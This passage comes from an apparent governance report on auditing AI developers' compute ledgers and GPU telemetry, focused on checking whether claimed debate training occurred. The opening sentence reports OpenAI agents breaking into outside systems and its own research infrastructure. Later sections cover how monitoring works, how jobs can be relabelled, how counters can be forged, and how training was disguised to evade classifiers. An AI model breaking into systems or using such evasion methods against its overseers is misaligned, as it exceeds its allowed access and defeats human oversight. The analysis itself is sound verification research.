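One week may also be unrepresentative. Data that OpenAI released in September 2026 show how much an allocation can change in that time. The company had tightened security after its agents broke into outside systems and its own research infrastructure in July. On 7 August, it further restricted work on a model called Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

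OpenAI gave only these relative changes in its text, but they are enough to work out the shares. Let $A$ be the earlier Astra allocation and $O$ the allocation to everything else:

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A \quad\Rightarrow\quad O \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models therefore had about 25% of the reinforcement-learning GPUs in the analysis before the change and about 11% a week later, while the total number of these GPUs fell by only about 2%. The shift would not have been visible from the total alone, and the Astra share in either week would have been a poor estimate of the share in the other.

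OpenAI says that most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning in the same data between 20 July and 6 August, measured by GPU allocation, was done to test new safety and security measures. Such jobs would look like reinforcement learning in chip readings, so a ledger would need an honest entry for purpose to separate them from runs meant to improve a model for release.

The disclosure also suggests that detailed reporting is feasible. OpenAI can evidently sort its compute allocations by week, type of training and class of model, and for some runs by purpose. Recording the source of the reward (a program, a reward model or a debate judge) would add one field to the same records. It is not publicly known whether the company already does this.

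### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations to check its figures. They would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They would also verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the compute shares.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a first example of what the public might learn from high-access work at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

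Details of post-training are likely to be confidential for the same reason. An evaluator might match the job logs of a debate run with checkpoints and report that the claim holds, but everyone else would have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence. That would still be much better than relying on a percentage reported by the company itself. It would work best if the evaluator could say publicly which records it examined and how it chose them, since neither would reveal much about the training method.

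### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another figure of 20%, unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It appears in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which estimates the cost of monitoring OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour while they train and work. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to a series of larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

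OpenAI's monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of a model called Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and says this varies substantially between workloads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that the company will not bill customers for the overhead.

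So the 20% is a share of monitored inference, not of OpenAI's total compute. If a tenth of the company's compute were monitored inference, monitoring would add 2% to the total. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company has promised more detail but has not yet said how it measured the added compute.

Within a single training run, the overhead of monitoring depends on the unit. Suppose that monitoring a rollout takes 20% as much compute as generating it, that generating rollouts takes 85% of the run's chip-hours, and that monitoring uses the chips as inefficiently as generation does. Monitoring all the rollouts then adds 17% to the run's chip-hours. It adds only 5% to the run's FLOP, because training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it, which makes generation a quarter of the total. A developer could truthfully report the overhead of the same system as 20%, 17% or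 5%.

The size of this overhead makes it harder to confirm debate training. In the earlier estimate for a million debates, the small judge added 17% to the debaters' chip-hours, which is close to what OpenAI reports for monitoring. In both cases another model reads and assesses what the trained model wrote. A count of chip-hours doesn't show whether that assessment was used as a reward, as in debate training, or to trigger alerts, as in monitoring. A developer that already monitors its rollouts could therefore present the monitoring as judging, since it would have real inference jobs of about the right size.

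### Evon's table of GPU-hours

Gnani.AI, the company behind the Indian-language model Evon, has published the closest public record to a compute ledger. Its technical report, released in October 2026, gives GPU-hours for the stages of training. The reinforcement-learning run that produced the released model took only about 4% as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning, although the report's summary presents it as the source of the model's gains in mathematics and science.

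Gnani.AI also published its model's lineage, which may be as useful to a checker as the compute hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* traces ten steps from a public Nvidia model to the released version and identifies the experimental branches that contributed nothing to it. A developer making a claim about debate would need to provide the same kind of statement.

The GPU-hour table lists stages but leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries, some of which were substantial. Early in the project, for example, the developers added 32,000 entries to the model's vocabulary and tried to train only those, keeping the old entries frozen. A setting in the training software let the old entries drift by about 4% over 8,000 iterations, and the model's score on a common-sense test fell almost to the level of random guessing. The developers then changed the software to restore the old entries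 after every update. The failed run used GPU time but is not one of the ten stages in the table.

How much these gaps matter depends on what is being checked. A regulator looking for undeclared training would want every failed run in the ledger. If the claim is that a developer did at least a certain amount of work, leaving out failed runs is safer because it cannot inflate the total. But the ledger will then fall short of the invoices, perhaps by a lot. In the Cantonese project, failed attempts added 46% to the reinforcement-learning hours. A checker cannot tell from the total whether a difference that large comes from failed runs or something else.

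Outsiders can check only part of Evon's account. The starting model and the released one are public, so anyone can download them and confirm that the weights differ. But outsiders must rely on Evon's figure for the GPU-hours used in between, unless whoever supplied the chips confirms it.

### Company accounts and legal duties

Financial reports contain independently audited figures, but in very broad categories. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to release documents that break down their spending. These documents use ordinary accounting categories, such as research and the cost of serving customers. An auditor confirming a research budget has no reason to check whether a reward came from a debate or a program.

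A simpler proposal is for each company to state how much compute went into each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies know these numbers and could publish them right away. This would help people follow the growth of AI, but a single total per model would combine pre-training with every later stage. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go much further, proposing that companies log every workload in GPU-hours for auditors to check.

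Existing law requires little more detail about compute than a single total. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliges developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must state the computational resources used in training (for instance, the number of FLOP) and the training time, and it must describe the training methods. The Act doesn't require developers to state how much compute each method used, so the documentation could give one figure for all of training and mention separately that the developer used debate.

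The total is cumulative, and the Act's recitals name pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count towards its threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow developers to estimate the total from their hardware, using the number of chips, how long they ran and their utilisation, or from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. Neither method requires a separate figure for each post-training step. The million debates estimated earlier come to $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.05% of the threshold, which is too small to show in a rounded total.

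California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model above the threshold, but they don't have to disclose how much compute they used or how it was divided. Many important models may fall below the threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training.

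Another part of SB 53, which may be more relevant here, forbids developers of such models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the models or how they manage that risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that falsely said it had trained a model with debate to keep it under control might break this rule. Its scheduler logs and checkpoints could become evidence in court, even though the statute doesn't require the company to publish them.

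## Checking that a compute ledger adds up and is labelled truthfully

A compute ledger can fail to add up, or it can add up but contain false job descriptions. Compute accounting can reveal the first fault, but a developer can exaggerate its oversight work without changing the total chip-hours by misdescribing what the chips were doing.

### Comparing the supply of compute with its uses

Compute accounting resembles a cash audit, with chip-hours in place of money. The supply is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, and the uses are the declared jobs and idle time:

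$$\text{chips} \times \text{hours} = \text{declared jobs} + \text{idle time} + \text{unexplained remainder}$$

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used the term more narrowly in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They wanted cloud providers to estimate how much compute a customer's workload had used, partly so that governments could tell whether the customer had trained a model large enough to report. They argued that providers already have most of the data for this, and that the same data can show whether a workload was large-scale training or inference. A provider would need the customer's code and data to confirm finer details, such as the type of training data. It would also need them to confirm the source of a training reward.

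Baker and colleagues use the term for the whole comparison. In one of their schemes, the verifier uses its own physically secured chips to check that the declared jobs are reproducible and that their compute adds up to a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) deals with an earlier step, deciding which development activities count towards a model's compute. The aim is to find rules that companies can't easily game and that don't discourage them from managing risks.

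A compute ledger measured in chip-hours almost always balances. The scheduler either assigns a chip to a job or leaves it free, so its log accounts for every hour, whatever the jobs did. A more demanding check is to test whether the declared jobs needed the chips they held.

### Three ways to test the declared jobs

Baker and colleagues suggest doing this check by assuming efficient execution, estimating the hardware's operations from measurements, or matching physical signatures. The formulas below are simple ways to write each option.

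To assume efficient execution, the verifier works out how long each declared job would have taken on a well-run system and treats any further time as unexplained:

$$R = H - \sum_j \frac{W_j}{3600\,P\,u^*_j}$$

Here $R$ is the remainder in chip-hours, $H$ is the supply, $W_j$ is the FLOP that job $j$ requires, $P$ is a chip's peak rate per second and $u^*_j$ is the best utilisation the job could reach. This calculation suits a search for hidden training, because a developer can't explain away missing hours by saying that its software was slow. However, it can make honest reinforcement learning look suspicious, because slow software is normal there. If the verifier assumed that rollouts could run at 10% utilisation and an honest developer managed 1%, nine-tenths of the developer's rollout hours would be counted in the remainder.

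The second method estimates the operations that the chips performed, $\hat{F}$, from measurements such as power, and subtracts the operations that the declared jobs should have needed:

$$R_{\text{FLOP}} = \hat{F} - \sum_j (1 + r_j)\,W_j$$

The term $r_j$ accounts for repeated calculations, and is 0.5 in the earlier example of a run declared at $10^{25}$ FLOP. A verifier who left it out would find an unexplained $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousand times the estimated compute for a million debates.

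Power is also a poor guide to FLOP when chips are generating text. Suppose a chip draws 500 watts above idle while training at 40% of a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. That is 1.25 trillionths of a joule per operation. While generating text, the same chip might draw 250 watts above idle, mostly to move data from memory, and reach only 1% of its peak. A verifier who applied the training figure for energy per operation would estimate 20 times as many operations as the chip performed.

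Readings from the chips might be more precise, but only if the developer can't alter them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that commercial GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have no sealed logging, and that anyone with privileged access to the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the GPUs' counters. A developer normally has that access on its own cluster.

Signature matching avoids the conversion to FLOP. The verifier compares a measured trace, such as power over time, with the trace that the declared job should produce:

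$$d_j = \frac{1}{T_j}\int_0^{T_j} \left| m(t) - s_j(t) \right| dt \le \tau$$

The measured trace is $m(t)$, the expected one is $s_j(t)$, $T_j$ is the length of the job, and $\tau$ is the largest average difference the verifier will accept. This method tests what kind of work a job was doing as well as how much. But it needs a reliable expected trace, and Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best utilisation and power signature as open research problems.

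### A reconciliation with numbers

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Over 30 days they supply 7.2 million chip-hours. Its ledger includes the million debates estimated earlier, at 7,200 chip-hours including judging and updates. The verifier can calculate the FLOP required for the three large entries but has to allow for a range of utilisation.

| Entry | Chip-hours in the ledger | Utilisation this implies | Plausible utilisation | Chip-hours the work could have taken |
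|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,000,000 | 35% | 30–40% | 2.6–3.5 million |
| Serving customers | 2,400,000 | 7% | 5–10% | 1.7–3.4 million |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | 5% | 3–10% | 0.5–1.7 million |
| Debate training | 7,200 | | | |
| Idle time and faults | 792,800 | | | |
| **Total** | **7,200,000** | | | |

The ledger balances exactly, but the work in the three large entries could together have taken from 4.8 to 8.5 million chip-hours. The gap between those figures is more than 500 times the debate entry. The errors in the three entries would probably partly cancel. If they are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 1.1 million chip-hours in either direction, which is still some 150 times the debate entry.

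To notice 7,200 missing chip-hours, the verifier would need to know the pre-training utilisation to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the other large entries about as precisely. Utilisation varies more than that in real jobs. The spread of about 5% in Evon's measured utilisation would amount to about 150,000 chip-hours in the invented pre-training job.

If the debates never ran, the developer could record 7,200 hours of idle time as debate, and the ledger would still balance. Idle time is especially convenient for this because nobody expects it to have a purpose.

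Any real reconciliation will also leave some discrepancies that nobody can explain at first. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that both sides should test the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. They should also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends by attributing the anomaly to technical error or malice. Otherwise a verifier may excuse real violations as malfunctions, or treat every bug as a violation until the agreement collapses. This is good advice for discrepancies large enough to notice, but a million missing short debates would be too small a discrepancy on this cluster to ever trigger the procedure.

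### Dean and Larsen's ledger for AI companies

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a more detailed scheme for keeping and auditing a ledger. They want companies to slow AI progress by moving compute away from work that makes models more capable, so they mainly need to know what share of compute such work receives.

**Logging.** The company records every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the period in which it ran. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

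| Kind of job | Person or account | Contents | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training; research jobs launched |
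| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript | Jobs that it monitors |

The company keeps no transcript where it has agreed not to retain the text.

Debate training would produce more than one kind of ledger entry. Dean and Larsen count reinforcement-learning rollouts as internal inference, so the arguments would appear there, with their transcripts and a note that they feed into training. Weight updates would appear under research and development, with the code and datasets. An auditor with both sets of entries could examine the method and effect of the debates as well as the amount of compute. No published record from a leading developer allows this.

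**Weighting.** Companies own several generations of chips, so the scheme converts their hours into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. If $h_i$ is the hours on chip type $i$ and $w_i$ is the value of one such hour relative to an H100, the total is

$$\text{H100-equivalent hours} = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The right weight for an hour of chip time depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but reads its memory about 40% faster. An H200 hour therefore counts as 1 H100 hour by arithmetic and about 1.4 by memory speed, which matters more for generating text. The company could change the recorded size of a debate run by about 40% by choosing different weights. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish its conversion ratios, so that outsiders could at least see which it chose.

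AI classifiers and human reviewers then divide the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. The company separately estimates idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report about every two weeks. In their invented example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse, 4% to other research and development, and 7% to idle chips. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the company later trains on, which they add to the capabilities total. The report would also explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, weighted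 by compute.

They want companies to publish these figures under rules that penalize false statements, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully themselves if they risk liability.

**Auditing.** An outside auditor verifies the report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into checking that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation and making sure there is no hidden compute. Both tasks are essential to Lifland's purpose because he is mainly concerned with companies that do forbidden work out of sight. For a debate claim, checking the visible compute matters much more than ruling out hidden compute, because the developer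 wants the auditor to see the work it says it did.

### Would an error of 6% be small enough?

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram shows seven kinds of attack, five between the chips and the database, where jobs enter the log, and two at the sorting stage. The two at the sorting stage are using compute outside the company's own records and misclassifying capabilities work. They worry most about these two because both can happen without deliberate deception, as staff gradually adjust their choices to improve the published figure. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they aren't doing either.

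When a developer claims to have trained a model using debate, its own compute records will leave out real oversight work if the judge ran on another company's service. Misclassification is a more serious problem because it can make the records show oversight work that never happened.

Dean and Larsen argue that the error could be as low as about 6% with additional audit measures, even if companies are under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate, and they say in their introduction to the proposal that they are not very confident in any given detail.

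An error of 6% may be quite good for the paper's own purpose. The paper discusses capping capabilities work at 15% of compute. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, the true share under such a cap could be 21%, still far below the 66% in the paper's example without a cap.

A 6% error would be far too large for checking a single post-training step. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, and 6% of that is about 2 million. The million debates in the earlier estimate would use 7,200 chip-hours, so 280 million debates could fit within the error. Even a million debates of a million tokens each would take only 560,000 chip-hours to generate, or 1.7% of the total.

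This conclusion holds even if the 6% applies to each category separately and the auditor somehow knows that the debates belong in the 4% for non-capabilities research. That category would contain about 1.3 million chip-hours, with an error of about 80,000, which is still enough for 11 million short debates.

The random project descriptions would help only a little. If the company had put the million debates in the non-capabilities category, they would make up about 0.5% of that category's compute, and thirty independent draws would have about a 15% chance of including them. The chance might even be zero, because the Google DeepMind experiments suggest that debate can make a model more capable. If so, Dean and Larsen's rule would count the debates as capabilities work, and they propose descriptions only for non-capabilities projects.

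The auditor can still check a debate run, because an error rate for a whole category doesn't limit how well someone can examine one job in it. If a developer has made a specific claim, the auditor can ask for the relevant entries by name rather than rely on a random draw to find them. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would be much more useful for this than the published percentages.

### When real work has the wrong label

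Relabelling means recording real work done for one purpose as work done for another. Suppose a developer uses 7,200 chip-hours for ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the answers, and records the job as debate training. The chips, electricity and invoices are all genuine and the total is correct, so measuring the total more precisely can't reveal the false label.

Relabelling takes no extra compute, because the developer wanted to do the ordinary training anyway. The main difficulty is keeping other records consistent with the false label, and a verifier can make that harder by asking for records that different people or systems created.

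Dean and Larsen's categories wouldn't expose this example either. Both the real job and the invented one would probably count as capabilities work, so the published shares would be the same. One advantage of their rule is that a company couldn't lower its capabilities share by describing ordinary training as debate. But an auditor checking only the shares would have no reason to ask which kind of reinforcement learning took place.

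The most direct evidence is the code that calculates the reward. In debate training like Google DeepMind's, the program has to obtain a critique, give the judge both the solution and the critique, and turn the verdicts into opposing rewards for the two players. An auditor who can read the code could check for those steps. A job's name and file names are much less informative. Dean and Larsen's diagram includes an example entry for a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours, which is more than the total estimated for a million debates. The only labels for the work in that entry are "evals.py" and "rl-envs-v2".

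The auditor must also know that the code the developer provides is the code that ran. When a job starts, a logging system can record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short string calculated from its files that changes if anyone edits them. The auditor can then compare it with the fingerprint of the provided code. This works only if the developer couldn't change the log afterwards, so the auditor should receive a copy of each fingerprint when the job starts.

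Dataset and model identifiers allow further comparisons. In the earlier estimate, the debaters wrote 6 billion tokens, including 4 billion of private reasoning that the judge never saw. The judge, a much smaller model, read the other 2 billion and wrote 8 billion tokens of verdicts, because it judged each debate eight times. If a program had scored the answers instead, the internal inference logs should contain no traffic to a judge model. If a judge had scored solutions without any opposing argument, the logs would contain judge traffic but no critiques. An auditor could compare these token counts with the number of transcripts, then check that the transcripts were used in the training job in question.

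The links between entries would also help an auditor tell judging from monitoring, because Dean and Larsen's monitoring entries list the jobs being monitored. If the company had logged a job as monitoring in August, it would have trouble presenting it as debate judging in December. Giving the auditor regular copies of the ledger would therefore be valuable, because the company would have to choose its labels before it knew which claims it would later want to make.

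An auditor can use user accounts to see who started a job and find people to interview. An engineer who worked on a real debate run should be able to explain how long the critiques were and what happened when the judge was unreliable. Interviewing people separately could reveal inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues consider interviews fairly simple to introduce, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. Whistleblower programmes have a similar weakness because they depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Falsely labelling one job may take only a few accomplices, far fewer than hiding a data centre would.

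Interviews will also be less useful where AI agents start many of the jobs, because the human owner may not know how the reward worked. The agent's instructions and logs could then be better evidence than the owner's memory. Dean and Larsen's records include the agent that launched each research job.

Most of these checks require access to confidential code, data and staff. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, cloud providers could offer "confidential computing" services that let customers prove detailed facts about a workload without revealing other sensitive data. Baker and colleagues expect that technical methods on and around the chips could still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress, but that methods relying on personnel could provide some assurance with little preparation. For now, an auditor would probably have to read the code and talk to the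 people who ran it.

### Jobs with more than one purpose

One objection is that research jobs often have several purposes, so no single label is clearly true or false. A team might train a model with debate because it wants safer behaviour, better mathematics scores and a publishable result.

Dean and Larsen accept that they can't define capabilities work precisely, but they don't think its exact boundary matters as long as a company can't use compute outside the category to make its models much more capable. Under their rule, a job that serves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work, however strong its safety purpose.

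Westover and Sheffield say that limiting the activities a workable definition covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies change or redescribe their work to fall outside the definition. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety and gives outsiders access to the models. If the boundary proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

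These rules count doubtful cases in the category that a company wants to keep small. With a debate claim, the developer wants the debate total to be large, so a verifier should leave doubtful cases out of it.

Mixed purposes are also less of a problem for debate than for capabilities work. A reviewer has to predict a job's consequences to decide whether it is capabilities research, but can identify debate training from what the program did. If models argued opposing sides and a judge's verdict supplied the reward, it was debate training, even if the team only wanted better mathematics scores.

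A run is harder to classify when a judge scores some prompts and a program scores the others. In the Evon experiment, the judge scored 70% of the prompts but about 80% of the examples that affected the weights. Suppose a developer used the same mix in a run of 10,000 chip-hours, with a debate before each of the judge's verdicts. It could claim 10,000 chip-hours of debate training by counting the whole run, about 8,000 by counting the examples that affected the weights, or 7,000 by counting prompts. Debated prompts would probably take longer than the others, so 7,000 might be too low. The developer could avoid the ambiguity by logging the time spent on each kind of prompt separately.

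## Experiments that identify workloads from readings on the chip

An auditor who can't read a developer's code might still check part of a compute ledger by workload classification, inferring what kind of job a chip ran from readings such as power draw and memory use. Researchers can now tell ordinary training from ordinary inference very accurately, using readings that recent Nvidia chips already provide. Debate training is harder to check this way because more than half the chip-hours in the earlier estimate for a million debates went to inference, and no published experiment has tried to tell that kind of inference from any other.

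### What a chip does differently during training

When a model processes text, the chip multiplies numbers representing the text by the weights of one layer after another. This is called the forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the result. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so training takes three times the arithmetic of inference.

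Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current that a GPU drew and found that the weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so it draws less current than the forward and backward passes before it.

In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPUs' own power readings ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Power followed a regular pattern during fine-tuning. Each forward pass produced a short burst of high power, each backward pass produced a longer, more variable burst, and power dropped whenever the software saved a checkpoint.

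Inference has a distinctive pattern of power use. The chip draws a lot of power during prefill, a short phase in which it reads the prompt, and less during decoding, when it writes the answer token by token.

Training on several chips also produces distinctive traffic between them. In data-parallel training, for example, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, so the chips must combine the weight changes they compute before each update. Running inference with a large model on several chips also sends data between them, but there are no weight changes to combine.

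### Nine readings, once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether these differences show up in very basic readings. Nvidia's management software reports how busy the GPU's processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data transfer to and from the host computer. Reading these nine counters once a second doesn't measurably slow the job and reveals nothing about the model's weights or training data.

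The researchers made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads by their count, although their table lists only 149. They used nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, mostly by language models, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

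The software divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages, trends and repeating patterns. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labelled each window by vote, and 98.2% of the labels were correct. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training.

The version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for deployment first determines whether a job is machine learning, then whether it is training. The second stage uses only changes in power and memory use over time, not their absolute levels, which makes it less likely to mistake the characteristics of one chip for a sign of training. When the researchers trained a classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy never fell below 99.4%, so a verifier may not need a new classifier whenever a developer buys new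 chips.

### Trying to hide training from the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained it with the new examples. The last column below gives the results when the classifier had been trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

| Round | Disguise | Training recognised by the previous classifier | Recognised after retraining, disguise unseen |
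|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other kinds of computing | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier's internals | 6–100% | 43–87% |

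The 43% figure is for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, when it was hidden among large amounts of inference. Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic between chips, although none of their nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs.

They also argue that energy use will remain hard to disguise, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. This ratio would be more useful if the verifier knew how much text the chips had processed. A developer hiding a training run wouldn't disclose that amount, but one claiming to have trained on N debates would have to, so the verifier could at least calculate the minimum energy the claimed training would have used.

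A developer making such a claim wants its training to be detected, so the fall to 43% is less worrying here than it would be for enforcing a ban. The 3.06% rate at which other work is mistaken for training matters more. That rate comes from jobs that nobody had designed to look like training. All 20 families of disguise in the study hide training rather than imitate it, so the study doesn't measure how far a developer could raise the rate on purpose.

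### Whether the readings can be trusted

These results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that a developer's hardware would have to provide:

- The developer's software can't change the counter values before the monitor reads them.
- The chip signs its readings on the way to the verifier, so that nobody can substitute readings from a different job or replay old ones.
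- The monitoring software starts only in a verified form, so that nobody can replace the classifier with one that gives a convenient answer.

Current GPUs don't meet the first condition when the developer controls the host computer, as explained earlier. Without these guarantees, a developer that had done one real debate run could resubmit its readings as evidence of a second run. Telemetry from the developer's own cluster would then be no more independent as evidence than the developer's job names.

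An outside meter could expose crude forgeries of the power reading. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with the power measured by a plug at the wall for 49 workloads. For undisguised workloads, wall power rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. Some disguises made the CPU work hard, adding 180–230 watts that the GPU's counters missed, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary jobs.

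*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes four tests that don't use the chip's counters and are meant to work even if the developer has tampered with both the GPU and the host computer. In three of them, the verifier sends the chip a stream of puzzles and times the answers. One puzzle requires searching for a number with a particular property, another requires a long chain of calculations that can't run in parallel, and the third uses the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in AI. If a language model is using the same parts of the chip, the answers arrive late.

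In the fourth test, the verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that uses it. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had been moved to the host's memory. The researchers could tell when a 72-billion-parameter model had pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory.

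The puzzles noticeably slow other work on the chip and use extra power. The memory test hardly slows other work, but it occupies most of the memory that a large model would need. The researchers ran language-model inference alongside the tests but did not compare it with training or measure error rates. The tests can currently suggest that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but they cannot identify the work it is doing.

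They are also better suited to finding hidden work than to confirming claimed work. A quick answer shows that the chip had spare capacity, but a late answer is weaker evidence that the chip was busy, because a developer could delay the reply to make an idle chip look busy.

### More detailed counters

Other counters record what each small program on the GPU does, including how much data it loads. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such counters to check inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system reads 24 of them and separates families of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

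sept-usc's *Wave*, the code released with the paper, presents the task as checking the size of a model. One of its tests asks whether a cloud service is running a model at least as large as it claims, using claims set 25% above or below the true size. This is unusually relevant to debate, because the verifier is looking for a lower limit. The same method might show whether a developer had used the large judge that it described or a much smaller and cheaper one.

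The slowdown would make this practical only for samples. At the estimated 7,200 chip-hours for a million debates, profiling 1% of the work would take about 940 to 3,900 chip-hours, or 13–54% as much as the whole run. The verifier would also have to trust the profiling software on the developer's machine or rerun the sample independently.

### How many training labels would be right

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms if most of the work it examines is something else. Suppose a verifier collects a million 30-second windows, or about 8,300 chip-hours of readings, and 5% of them are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would label these numbers of windows as training:

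$$50{,}000 \times 0.989 = 49{,}450 \quad \text{correctly}$$

$$950{,}000 \times 0.0306 = 29{,}070 \quad \text{wrongly}$$

Only 63% of the labels would be right. The figure was 97.4% in the researchers' data because slightly more than half of their windows came from training.

A verifier that only needs the total can correct for this. If $q$ is the share of windows labelled as training, the true share $p$ should be about

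$$p = \frac{q - 0.0306}{0.989 - 0.0306}$$

In the example, $q$ is 7.85% and $p$ comes out at the correct 5%. But the correction works only if the error rates are the same on the developer's cluster as in the laboratory. If the false-positive rate on the cluster were 4.06%, the verifier would calculate 6% and credit the developer with a fifth more training than it had done. Rahman and Tajdari name serving many users at once as a notable gap in their tests, and large developers do a lot of it.

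The false alarms alone could hide a debate run. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, customer service and idle time took up 3.2 million chip-hours in a month. A false-positive rate of 3.06% would mislabel about 98,000 of those chip-hours as training, while the weight updates for a million debates would take about 3,300 chip-hours.

The classifier is much more useful if the ledger records which chips did the updates and when, because the verifier then doesn't need to search the whole cluster. A window is about 32 times as likely to be labelled as training when the chip was training as when it wasn't (0.989 divided by 0.0306). If two independent windows both got that label, the combined ratio would be about 1,000. Neighbouring windows aren't independent, since a classifier that misreads a job once will probably misread it again. Still, if a developer claimed thousands of chip-hours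 of weight updates on particular chips and almost none of the windows were labelled as training, there would be strong reason to doubt the claim, provided the readings were genuine.

### Why the label says little about debate

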